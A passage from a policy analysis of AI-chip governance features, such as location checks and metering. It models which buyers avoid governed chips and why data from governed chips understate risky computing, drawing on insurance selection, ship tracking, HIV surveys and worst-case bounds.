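When two methods disagree, choices made with real money should count for more than survey answers. Three times the weight is a reasonable start, though this is a judgement. For example, if a survey experiment finds that 8% of lawful private buyers' computing power would leave over a location check at a 2% premium, and a trial with real discounts finds 3%, the weighted figure is about 4%. This is above the starting estimate of 1% for location checks but within its range of 0.2% to 5%.

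No method works for every group, so a forecast for the whole market has to combine several.

| Buyer | Best starting point | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion-minded | Completed black-market purchases, for features that stop the chip | The cost of renting abroad |
| Confidentiality | A choice experiment | Take-up of voluntary metering at different discounts |
| Sovereignty | The expected loss from a shutdown | Public tenders in which a government paid more or accepted slower chips |
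| Frontier developer | Interviews about cost and exposure | What the developer has already agreed to let outsiders inspect |

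## Calculating who stays on governed chips

An assessor can work out who leaves governed chips by estimating what each group of buyers would pay to avoid a feature. Buyers leave if that amount is larger than the ungoverned premium.

Whether the governed chips end up doing safer work depends on which buyers leave. Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, rank customers by how much they would pay for a policy and ask whether expected claims rise or fall with that amount. Selection is adverse if the customers who would pay the most are the most expensive to insure, and "advantageous" if they are the cheapest. For chips, the assessor can rank buyers by how much they would pay to avoid the governance feature and check whether risk rises with that amount.

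Suppose *C* is coverage of all computing, *g* is the risky share of the work on governed chips, and *u* is the risky share on ungoverned ones. The risky share of all computing, *R*, is then a weighted average:

*R* = *C* × *g* + (1 − *C*) × *u*

So *g* can be below *R* only if *u* is above it. Governed chips become safer than average only if the buyers who leave are riskier than average, so buyers' aversion to governance features has to rise with their risk. Coverage of risky computing is *C* × *g* ÷ *R*.

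### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The market has 1,000 units of demand, and a unit could be any fixed amount of computing, such as 100 H100-equivalents.

| Buyers | Units | Would pay to avoid the feature | Risky share of their work | Risky units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 860 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.86 |
| Averse but lawful | 120 | Evenly spread from 0 to 60% | 0.1% | 0.12 |
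| Evasion-minded | 20 | 100% | 30% | 6.00 |
| All | 1,000 | | 0.7% | 6.98 |

At a premium of 40%, every ordinary buyer stays. The averse lawful buyers who would pay between 40% and 60% leave, and they account for a third of that group, or 40 units. All 20 evasion-minded units leave too. That leaves 940 units on governed chips, or 94% of all computing, but only 0.94 of those units are risky work, about 13% of all risky work. The other 6.04 risky units are in the ungoverned pool of 60 units and make up about 10% of it.

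The same steps give the results at other premiums.

| Ungoverned premium | Lawful units that leave | Evasion-minded units that leave | Coverage of all computing | Coverage of risky computing | Risky share of the ungoverned pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 978 | 20 | 0.2% | Under 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 88% | 13% | 5% |
| 40% | 40 | 20 | 94% | 13% | 10% |
| 70% | 0 | 20 | 98% | 14% | 30% |
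| 120% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | No pool |

Raising the premium from 10% to 70% has almost no effect on how much risky work stays on governed chips, but an inspector should be more suspicious of a buyer who avoids them at the higher premium. About one unit in 20 in the ungoverned pool is risky at 10%, compared with nearly one in three at 70%, because the lawful objectors have gone back to governed chips.

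The 1% row resembles the market that Clipper phones and smart guns faced. When the ungoverned product costs about the same, even buyers who only slightly dislike the governance feature choose the ungoverned product, so the governed one has almost no customers.

The 120% row is the most artificial. It assumes that evasion-minded buyers would pay a premium of at most 100%, but sellers in China were recently asking about 450% more than the American price for a B300 server. Even if nobody pays that much, a barred buyer who can't use a governed chip might well pay a premium of more than 100%. And if the premium is too high for such buyers, some of them will go without chips instead of accepting the feature, so the regulator will see less of the risky work because less of it is being done.

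In the example, every buyer who switches between governed and ungoverned chips as the premium moves between 2% and 60% is lawful, so making the feature less annoying would bring back only lawful buyers. Suppose the chip maker halves the burden on averse lawful buyers, so that they would pay between 0 and 30% extra to avoid the feature. At a 40% premium, all of them then stay on governed chips. Coverage of all computing rises from 94% to 98%, but coverage of risky computing rises by less than one percentage point.

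### The supply of ungoverned chips sets the premium

Nobody chooses a 40% premium, since it depends on how many ungoverned chips are for sale. In the example, when between 20 and 136 ungoverned units are for sale, the premium in percent is:

premium = 70 − (units for sale ÷ 2)

A supply of 60 units gives the 40% premium, and 120 units gives 10%. Lawful buyers take all of the additional 60 units, because the buyers who want to evade governance already have as many as they want.

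If only 20 units of ungoverned chips are for sale, the evasion-minded buyers outbid everyone else for all of them, at a premium between 60% and 100%. Lawful buyers may complain as much as before, but they stay on governed chips. So a shortage of ungoverned chips does little to stop evasion until it is severe. With 10 units for sale, half of the evasion-minded demand goes unmet. If those buyers accept governed chips, coverage of risky computing rises to 57%. If they go without, 3 units of risky computing don't happen.

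Lawful buyers may also refuse to buy from smugglers at any price. If all the ungoverned chips are illegal, the 40 averse lawful units in the example never leave, and the pool consists of the 20 evasion-minded units. The assessor should therefore calculate one premium for smuggled chips and another for legal alternatives, such as a slower chip with no feature. A legal chip that does 60% as much work for the same price has a premium of 67%, which is more than any lawful buyer in the example would pay.

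### The screening argument

A regulator can still learn something from which buyers leave governed chips, even if it loses sight of most risky work. If most lawful buyers accept a feature, refusing it is unusual, so inspectors can focus on the buyers who refuse. Suppose inspectors have time to check 30 units. If they choose at random from the whole market, they should expect to find 0.2 units of risky work. If they choose from the ungoverned pool, they should expect to find 3 when ungoverned chips carry a 40% premium, but only 1.5 when the premium is 10%, because more of the buyers they visit just dislike the feature.

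IAPS made a similar argument for location checks. Regulators could concentrate on chips that never report, stop reporting, or report an implausible location, such as the middle of the Pacific. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes using timing checks first, then a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. Targeting inspections this way matters because inspectors' time is scarce. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close its resource gap.

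They also describe a simple way to follow up a lead. The agency picks a chip by its serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips are in a neighbouring country will struggle to do that. Removing a chip causes little disruption, since data centres already replace faulty ones. A company that objects to constant reporting might accept an occasional request like this, and so clear itself of suspicion.

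American customs officers have used a version of screening since 2001. In the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, companies accept extra security requirements in return for fewer inspections or faster processing, so officers can concentrate on other companies. According to *Supply Chain Security* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, participants accounted for over 51% of imports by value in fiscal 2023 but were involved in only about 1% of the security incidents recorded from 2020 to 2024.

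At face value, other importers had about 100 times as many incidents per dollar of cargo. The true gap is probably smaller, because officers inspect participants less and so find fewer incidents. GAO also warns that the data are incomplete, partly because the agency doesn't collect the incidents that participants report themselves. Still, officers would have to be missing a lot of incidents to close the gap, so the programme is decent evidence that volunteers can be much safer than the rest.

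### Where screening fails

Some buyers with something to hide will volunteer for governed chips. About 480 participants in the customs programme, or 4%, were involved in roughly 2,200 incidents, nearly half of them drug-related. One company escaped penalty after an incident in 2021 and was involved in dozens more before the agency suspended it two years later. Smugglers have a reason to join a scheme that reduces inspections, and a chip buyer hiding a forbidden use at an approved site has the same reason to accept a location check. If half of the evasion-minded buyers in the example accepted the feature for this reason, governed chips would hold 56% of risky computing, and the risky share of the ungoverned pool would fall from 10% to 6%. Inspectors therefore need to keep making some random visits to buyers with clean records.

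Screening also needs a list of who refused. A regulator can notice a known customer that rejects the feature or a registered chip that stops reporting, but not a company that bought through three middlemen and appears in no record. If all 40 lawful refusers in the example are visible but only 5 of the 20 evasion-minded units are, 3% of the visible refusers' work is risky, and inspecting all of them would uncover only 22% of all risky work.

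Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme partly because it then relied on inspecting facilities one by one. The agency later began using a much broader range of information about each country. For chips, that information could include customs records, electricity use, or the gap between what a company imported and what it can account for, which is what drew attention to Megaspeed.

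A chip can also fail to respond to a timing check for a legitimate reason. The check works only once somebody has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so a chip in a crate or a warehouse can't respond. A regulator that investigated every unresponsive chip would spend much of its time on delayed shipments.

In the simplest theory of disclosure, almost no buyer should refuse metering. Say that buyers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that accepting metering reveals a buyer's score. If inspectors assume that a buyer who refuses has the average score of 50, everyone above 50 will accept. The average score among those who refuse is then 25, so everyone above 25 accepts, and so on until only the worst buyers refuse. This is Akerlof's used-car problem, except that sellers of good cars can prove their quality.

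The result changes if metering has a cost. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) study companies that each know their own cost of disclosure, which outsiders can only guess. A company discloses if its value minus that cost is at least the average value of the companies that stay silent, because outsiders assume a silent company is worth that average.

A similar small example shows why the guessing matters. If metering places a burden of 20 points on every buyer, everyone with a score below 40 refuses, and the average refuser scores 20. Now suppose the average burden is still 20, but half the buyers have no burden and the other half have a burden of 40, and inspectors can't tell which is which. Buyers with no burden refuse if they score below about 28, and the others refuse if they score below about 68. The share of buyers who refuse rises from 40% to 48%, and about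 a fifth of the refusers now score above 50. Inspectors therefore can't distinguish a hospital with a good record and a real confidentiality problem from a buyer that refuses only because its record is terrible.

Bertomeu and colleagues show that everyone may still disclose, despite the cost, when very bad outcomes are common enough, because being mistaken for one of the worst cases is then worse than disclosing. An ordinary company therefore has a strong reason to accept the meter if inspectors think that a refuser could be running a weapons laboratory.

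A regulator can make refusal more informative by removing the honest reasons for it. Cryptocurrency mixers, which pool people's coins to hide who paid whom, may be an example. In 2022 the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer that thieves had used to launder money. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, users moved to services that let them prove their funds were clean. A mixer called Railgun added such a proof in May 2023, and its share of mixer transactions rose from 13% in 2022 to 71% in 2025.

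Some of those users may just have been avoiding a sanctioned service. Railgun's screening also depends on blacklists, which miss thieves nobody has identified yet. But the shift suggests that many people who want privacy will accept a narrow check. A chip regulator could make refusals more informative in the same way by accepting a yearly usage total instead of an hourly log.

### Changing the assumptions

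The example's result that governed chips run only 13% of risky computing depends heavily on how harmless lawful work is assumed to be. The table keeps the premium at 40% and varies other assumptions.

| Assumption | Coverage of all computing | Coverage of risky computing | Risky share of the ungoverned pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 94% | 13% | 10% |
| 10% of evasion-minded work is risky, not 30% | 94% | 32% | 3% |
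| 1% of lawful work is risky, not 0.1% | 94% | 59% | 11% |
| Both changes together | 94% | 80% | 4% |
| Half of the evasion-minded buyers accept the feature | 95% | 56% | 6% |
| An ordinary developer with 200 units leaves | 74% | 11% | 2% |

With both changes, which match the earlier starting estimates for barred and permitted buyers, governed chips keep four-fifths of risky work, even though exactly the same buyers leave. Lawful buyers have 980 of the 1,000 units, so even a small risky share of their work exceeds everything the evasion-minded buyers do. An assessor with limited time should examine the risky share of lawful work, which people rarely discuss, before refining the estimate of what smugglers would pay.

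### One large developer leaves

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds around a quarter of the computing sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of its share comes from its own TPU chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The TPUs Google holds therefore make up roughly 19% of that total, and a governance feature found only on merchant chips would cover none of them.

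The 200 units in the table's last row are about that size. When they leave, coverage of all computing falls by 20 percentage points, but coverage of risky computing falls by only about 3, because the developer's work is no riskier than any other lawful work. The ungoverned pool also becomes much less suspicious on average, but this needn't confuse an inspector, who can see that a company the size of Google isn't using the feature and count it separately.

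The result is very different if the regulator is worried about the training of powerful models. Suppose 5% of the developer's work is risky on that definition, which adds 10 risky units. Governed chips then hold 64% of risky computing if the developer stays and 4% if it leaves. Because the forecast depends almost entirely on one company's decision, the assessor would do better to present two scenarios than an average of about a third, which would be wrong in both.

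Frontier developers also vary a lot in size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much computing five of them were using in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
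| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

If OpenAI avoided a meter, the regulator would lose coverage of almost three times as much of the group's computing as if SpaceXAI did. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The cloud company, rather than the developer, may therefore decide whether the chips are governed, and one company's decision can cover several developers.

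### When the averse buyers are the safer ones

In the example, averse lawful buyers are as risky as ordinary ones. In practice they may well be safer, since a company that worries about leaks probably also keeps good records and has lawyers who check its staff's work. Even if none of their work were risky, governed chips would still hold about 13% of risky computing at a 40% premium, because the evasion-minded buyers do most of the risky work and would leave anyway.

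Safer objectors matter much more when the evasion-minded buyers don't mind the feature. In a market where all 20 evasion-minded units are at approved sites and have a forbidden use to hide, a location check doesn't threaten those buyers, so they would pay nothing to avoid it. At a 40% premium, only the 40 averse lawful units leave. Governed chips then hold over 99% of risky computing, and the risky share of the work on governed chips rises slightly, from 0.70% to 0.72%. An inspector who chose to visit the buyers who refused the feature would find less risky computing than one who visited buyers at random.

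Insurance researchers have found both patterns in real markets. Einav and Finkelstein describe a study of Medigap, the private insurance that tops up Medicare for older Americans. People with higher cognitive ability tended to buy more cover and to have lower medical costs, so insurers attracted customers who cost less to cover than adverse selection theory predicts. Something similar could happen with chips if the buyers who avoid a governance feature are mostly those careful enough to read the chip's documentation.

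The usual test for adverse selection compares the average claims of people with and without insurance. For chips, an assessor would compare the share of work that is risky on governed and ungoverned chips. The comparison should include only buyers who had the same choice at the same price. If a Malaysian neocloud has to use Fleet Intelligence and an American one doesn't, the two have not sorted themselves into governed and ungoverned chips.

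Even in a fair comparison, changed behaviour can look like sorting. If metering makes half of the risky users on governed chips give up their projects, those chips will look safer although nobody has left. Monitored drivers, for example, had fewer claims partly because they drove more carefully. By contrast, if governed chips turned out to be riskier than ungoverned ones despite the monitoring, safe buyers would almost certainly be leaving. The two groups are hard to compare because the regulator has far less data about the ungoverned chips.

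### Common errors

The share of chips covered is easy to mistake for the share of risk covered, so a forecast should always give the two figures separately and say what it counts as risky. If the five biggest owners all accepted a location check, it would cover 71% of the world's AI computing. An agency would learn almost nothing about smuggling from that check, because hardly anyone suspects those five of sending their own chips to Shenzhen. A high share of chips also doesn't guarantee a high share of frontier training, since Epoch AI found that most AI computing probably isn't used by the leading labs.

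Another mistake is to treat every buyer who refuses governed chips as a suspect. In the original example, these buyers' work is 14 times as likely to be risky, but 90% of it is harmless. A refusal is therefore enough to justify a question or a visit, but not a penalty.

Data on people who avoid being watched show a similar pattern. *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* studied Tor, which hides what its users do online. On an average day, about 6.7% of Tor users in a country connected to hidden services, which people use disproportionately for illicit purposes. The share was about 7.8% in politically free countries and 4.8% in unfree ones, where ordinary people have more reason to hide from the government. Visiting a hidden service isn't a crime in itself, so these figures are only a rough guide to wrongdoing. But they suggest that an inspector should treat a refusal as weaker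 evidence of wrongdoing when lawful buyers also have strong reasons to refuse, as a foreign ministry does when the feature is an off switch under American control.

The supply of ungoverned chips limits how many buyers can avoid a governance feature. Forecasters also tend to overlook this limit and subtract everyone who objects to the feature from the market. In the example, buyers of 136 units, including the evasion-minded buyers, would pay more than 2% to avoid the feature, so a forecaster using this method would predict 86% coverage. But if only 30 ungoverned units exist, coverage can't fall below 97%. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 came to about 3% of the world's AI computing, which would be 30 units in this market.

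Limiting the supply of ungoverned chips raises governed chips' share of all computing much more than their share of risky computing. With 30 ungoverned units for sale, evasion-minded buyers take 20 and the most averse lawful buyers take 10, at a premium of 55%. Governed chips then account for 97% of all computing but only 14% of risky computing.

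## What data from governed chips can and cannot show

In the worked example with a 40% premium, governed chips do 94% of all computing. If every governed chip had a perfect meter, the regulator would find that 0.1% of the computing it could see was risky. The true figure across all chips is 0.7%, so applying the 0.1% to the whole market would understate the risky share about sevenfold.

The other 6% of the computing is missing because its owners avoided the meter, and the owners with risky work had the most reason to do that. About 10% of the missing computing is risky. If it were missing because of broken cables, it would probably resemble the rest, and 0.1% would be about right as an estimate of the overall risky share.

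HIV surveys have the same problem. *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation* cites evidence that people who know or suspect they are HIV-positive are more likely to decline a test, so a survey that counts only people who were tested will tend to underestimate how common HIV is.

### Why more reports do not help

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula in 2018 for the error in an average taken from an incomplete set of data. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) writes it as:

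error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

For chips, *N* is the number in the market and *n* is the number that report. The standard deviation, *σ*, shows how much chips differ in whatever the regulator is measuring. The correlation between reporting and being risky is *ρ*, which is close to zero if the chips that report are a random sample.

If 94,000 of the market's 100,000 chips report, and each chip's work is either risky or not, the example gives −0.284 × 0.253 × 0.0833 = −0.006, an error of 0.6 percentage points. A random sample of about 194 chips would typically be off by the same amount.

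If the market were ten times bigger, with 940,000 chips reporting, the error would still be 0.6 points, and the reports would still be worth only 194 randomly chosen chips. But the usual margin of error ignores selection, so the range it gives for the risky share would narrow from 0.08%–0.12% with 94,000 reports to about 0.094%–0.106%. The regulator would be more confident in the same wrong answer, which Meng called the "Big Data Paradox". Reading each meter every second instead of every hour wouldn't help either, because the extra readings would come from the same chips.

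A regulator might try to fix the data by weighting it. If few Malaysian neoclouds report, for example, it could give extra weight to those that do. This assumes that the neoclouds that report resemble the ones that don't. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that a poll for the 2024 American presidential election stayed biased even though the pollsters had matched their sample to the population. Weighting neoclouds by size and location could also leave the data biased, because two of the same size in the same city can still differ in whatever makes one of them refuse a meter.

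### What ship tracking missed

Researchers have measured this kind of gap at sea. They have mapped the world's fishing using the positions that many ships broadcast through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). But many fishing boats don't have to carry AIS, and captains who want to hide their activity can switch it off.

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared the broadcasts with satellite images from 2017 to 2021. Most of the detection relied on radar, which picks up ships at night and through cloud, whether or not they broadcast. The images covered more than 15% of the ocean, where over three-quarters of industrial activity takes place. Neural networks detected the ships, estimated their length and classified them as fishing or non-fishing. The researchers then searched 53 billion AIS positions for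 a match to each ship.

In satellite images, 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels had no matching public AIS broadcast, compared with 21–30% of other vessels. AIS data alone suggested that Europe and Asia had similar amounts of fishing, but 70% of the fishing vessels in the images were in Asia. In the Mediterranean, AIS had shown more than ten times as many fishing hours in European countries' waters as in African countries' waters, but the images showed roughly equal numbers of vessels on the two sides.

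A ship that doesn't broadcast isn't necessarily breaking a rule. Some of the cargo ships and tankers probably did broadcast, but in places where satellites receive AIS poorly. The radar misses most boats under 15 metres, which seldom carry AIS, so the true untracked share is probably higher than the study found.

Ships that don't broadcast their position over AIS seem more likely to be fishing illegally or using forced labour. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, noted that only a handful of the few hundred vessels on a list of illegal fishing vessels had broadcast AIS in 2020 and 2021. Of about 200 vessels with reported forced labour, only about a quarter broadcast. However, in the two areas of ocean they studied, silent and broadcasting vessels fished in much the same places, so AIS gave a roughly accurate map of fishing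 there.

AIS missed about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels, while the meters in the chip example miss only 6% of computing. That 6% still includes 87% of the risky work, which is possible because risky work is rare. Chips are also harder to find than ships, since radar can't detect them inside a building.

### Users who behave better because they are watched

Monitoring can also make users behave better, as it did with the insured drivers. If metering cuts the risky share of work on governed chips from 0.2% to 0.1%, that is a real improvement, but it is weak evidence about the risky share on ungoverned chips, whose users aren't metered.

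If the users responsible had moved their projects to ungoverned chips instead of giving them up, the meters would also show about 0.1%, but the total risky work would not have changed. To find out whether projects were dropped or moved, a regulator could start metering at randomly chosen sites and compare them with sites that don't have meters yet. It would need another source of data for the unmetered sites, such as a cloud provider's billing records, and it would have to check whether customers were leaving the metered sites. Even a perfect comparison would cover only buyers who were on governed chips to begin with.

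### Worst-case bounds

The safest way to deal with missing data is to work out the lowest and highest answers it allows. In the example, 0.1% of the visible 94% of computing is known to be risky, which is 0.094% of all computing. The overall figure could therefore be anywhere from 0.094%, if none of the missing 6% is risky, to about 6.1%, if all of it is.

The economist Manski recommends starting with a range like this and then seeing how far believable assumptions narrow it (*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, 2026). His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

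| Assumption about the missing 6% | Risky share of all computing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09% to 6.1% |
| It is at least as risky as the visible work | 0.1% to 6.1% |
| It is at least as risky as the visible work, but no more than 30% of it is risky | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| It is exactly as risky as the visible work | 0.1% |

The true figure of 0.7% fits every row except the last. Statisticians call the last row's assumption "missing at random", and Manski thinks it is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. A regulator who quotes the meters' 0.1% for the whole market makes that assumption, perhaps without realizing it.

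Worst-case bounds are usually criticized as too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar method in 1954 and later decided that its errors were too large to be of use. For chips, the range at least measures coverage, since its width equals the share of computing that is missing. Cutting that share from 6% to 2% would narrow the range from 6 percentage points to 2.

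The bounds also depend on knowing how much computing is missing from the data and on the meters being accurate. If 1% of governed chips falsely report harmless work, the upper bound rises from 6.1% to about 7.0%.

### Selection models

A selection model is meant to estimate how risky the missing buyers are. In the best-known version, by the economist James Heckman, one equation predicts whether a buyer reports, and another predicts whether its work is risky. The model estimates both equations together and allows the unexplained reasons for reporting to be correlated with unexplained risk.

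Correcting reliably for buyers who don't report requires something that affects whether a buyer reports but not how risky the buyer is. For HIV surveys, McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues (2015), in *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates*, used the identity of the interviewer. Some interviewers persuade more people to take a test, but they don't affect who is infected. If the more persuasive interviewers find higher infection rates, the reluctant people they persuaded must be more likely to be infected. For chips, a randomly assigned discount for accepting a meter could serve the same purpose.

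*Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* applied such models to surveys of 142,706 people in seven African countries, 84.1% of whom gave a blood sample. The results differed most from those of standard corrections in Lesotho, by up to 5%. The chip example requires a far larger correction.

In that example, a selection model would fail completely. A discount worth 20% of the chip's price would bring all the averse lawful buyers back to governed chips but none of the evasion-minded ones, so the risky share of the visible work would stay at 0.1%. The model would show no link between reluctance and risk, and its estimate for the remaining 2% of computing would also be 0.1% risky, when the true figure is 30%. Selection models use reluctant buyers who can be persuaded to estimate what the missing buyers are like, so the estimates can be badly wrong if the riskiest buyers can't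 be persuaded.

Researchers also misuse these models. *Is the Magic Still There*, a review of their use in criminology, criticises studies that applied Heckman's two-step method to yes-or-no outcomes, and stresses that results depend heavily on finding a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. "Risky or not" is a yes-or-no outcome, so a chip study would need a version of the model designed for such outcomes. It should also report how much its estimate changes under different assumptions about the correlation, as the seven-country HIV study did.

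### Counting the missing chips

A regulator can estimate how many chips are missing by subtracting the number that report from the number manufacturers have made. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes checking the clusters that companies declare against several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and many small sites can increasingly work together on one training run.

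Public data already allow a rough count of advanced AI chips by owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further work.

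A small error in the estimated total number of chips can cause a large error in the number thought to be missing. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how it handled Oracle's chips, which had inflated its estimate of the world's computing power by about 5% (*Changelog*, 2026). If a regulator believes there are 100,000 chips, give or take 5%, and 94,000 report, then between 1,000 and 11,000 are missing. Manufacturers' serial numbers would give a much more accurate total than an outside estimate, but the regulator would still have to subtract chips that are broken, scrapped or in storage.

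Customs records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two customs agencies can also record the same legal shipment differently, so such a gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

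Even with an exact count, the regulator would know only how many chips are missing. That number determines the width of the worst-case range, but not where the true value falls within it.

### Comparing independent lists

A regulator could estimate the number of hidden data centres using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, then check what share of the next catch has marks. Suppose customs records reveal 60 unreported sites and informants reveal 40, with 12 sites on both lists. The customs list then includes 30% of the informants' sites. If it also includes 30% of all hidden sites, there are 200 in total, and 112 are on neither list.

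The method requires the two lists to be independent. If the informants got some leads from customs officers and the overlap is 24 sites, the estimate falls to 100. Epoch AI's diversion and resale estimates of smuggling would not be independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. With better lists, an overlap count could replace the assumption that about 25% of diversion has been discovered.

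Some sites are also harder to find than others, whichever list a regulator uses. Kroodsma and colleagues faced this problem when estimating how many ships neither broadcast AIS nor showed up on radar. Their radar images missed about a quarter of the ships that AIS showed were present. Radar detected over 90% of ships 60 metres long but only about 20% of those 20 metres long. It found 88 silent vessels in their Indian Ocean area. If it had missed a quarter of the silent ships too, there would have been about 120 in total. After accounting for ship size, the researchers estimated 172, plus or minus 30.

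That correction was possible because AIS data included the true size of many ships. A regulator has no comparable set of hidden data centres with known sizes, so its estimate would probably miss many of the smaller ones.

### Random inspections

If inspectors choose chips at random from manufacturers' records, owners can't opt out of the sample. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. The sample has to include chips that don't report, because a random sample of only governed chips would still miss the buyers who avoid them.

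Risky work is rare, so the sample must be fairly large. If inspectors check 300 chips and find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In the example, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 14 chips doing risky work, and inspectors would typically estimate the rate at between 0.3% and 1.1%.

That assumes the inspectors can see all 2,000 chips. About 40 of them would belong to buyers who want to evade the rules, and those buyers might have moved them to China, where American inspectors can't examine them. If inspectors examine only the other 1,960 and find two that are risky, the risky share of the sample is between 0.1% and 2.1%, depending on how many of the missing 40 are risky. This is still much narrower than the original range of 0.09% to 6.1%, and the inspectors also have the serial numbers of the 40 chips that their owners couldn't produce.

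Finding a chip doesn't show an inspector what it computed last month. The inspector would need a log, or readings from a sensor outside the chip, such as the power meters that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using to detect undeclared work.

### Power use and satellite images

A big data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these signs weaken at smaller sites.

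| Size of site | Power draw | Cooling equipment | How easy it is to spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, unusual for a building of its size | Satellites usually find it |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | Hard to tell from other buildings |
| 100 H100-equivalents | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside |

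The 10 MW limit for satellites rests on one study, in which software identified every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to establish an exact limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But the table covers only sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

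Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency miners, smelters and paper mills. A site drawing 0.1 MW is hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

Monitoring power use is a good way to detect secret training of the most advanced models. It is a poor way to detect military users because they can often manage with small clusters. It works best where the local government will let inspectors visit suspicious sites.

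### What governed-chip data is good for

A company can use the data to prove that its own chips comply. A signed reply showing that a chip was within 100 km of Singapore on Tuesday is valid however many other chips are missing from the data. A neocloud could support an export application with such replies for every chip it has bought, checked against the manufacturer's sales records. Otherwise, it could leave diverted chips off its list.

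The data can also show when a chip stops reporting. If 2% of 94,000 chips fail each year, about 36 will stop reporting in an average week, scattered across many sites. If 200 chips at one site stop on the same night and never return, an inspector should go there. AI Frontiers notes that even an imperfect location check can give early warning of smuggling. For this to work after a sale, somebody has to know where each chip is supposed to be. CSET recommends that the same body keep track of this however often a chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

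Data that give the wrong level can still show a trend. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defended a huge COVID-19 survey against critics who used Meng's correlation to measure its bias. They argued that the measure applies only to estimates of a single figure for the whole population, and that the survey worked well for its intended purpose. Paolo and colleagues likewise warn that their ship counts depend on which waters the satellites covered, but they consider the trends sound because they compared the same area over time. They found that fishing fell by about 12% at the start of the pandemic.

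For chips, the equivalent is to follow the same buyers over time. If they used 20% of their computing for training last year and 30% this year, training has probably grown among buyers like them. But if the mix of buyers changes, the data can show a trend that didn't happen. Suppose all the evasion-minded buyers in the example start on governed chips and leave when a stricter meter is introduced. The risky share of the visible work would fall from 0.7% to 0.1%, which the agency could report as an 86% reduction even though the total amount of risky work hadn't changed.

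The mix of buyers is likely to change quickly, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. An agency should therefore publish the trend for a fixed group of buyers next to the trend for all governed chips, along with how many of the fixed group have stopped reporting.
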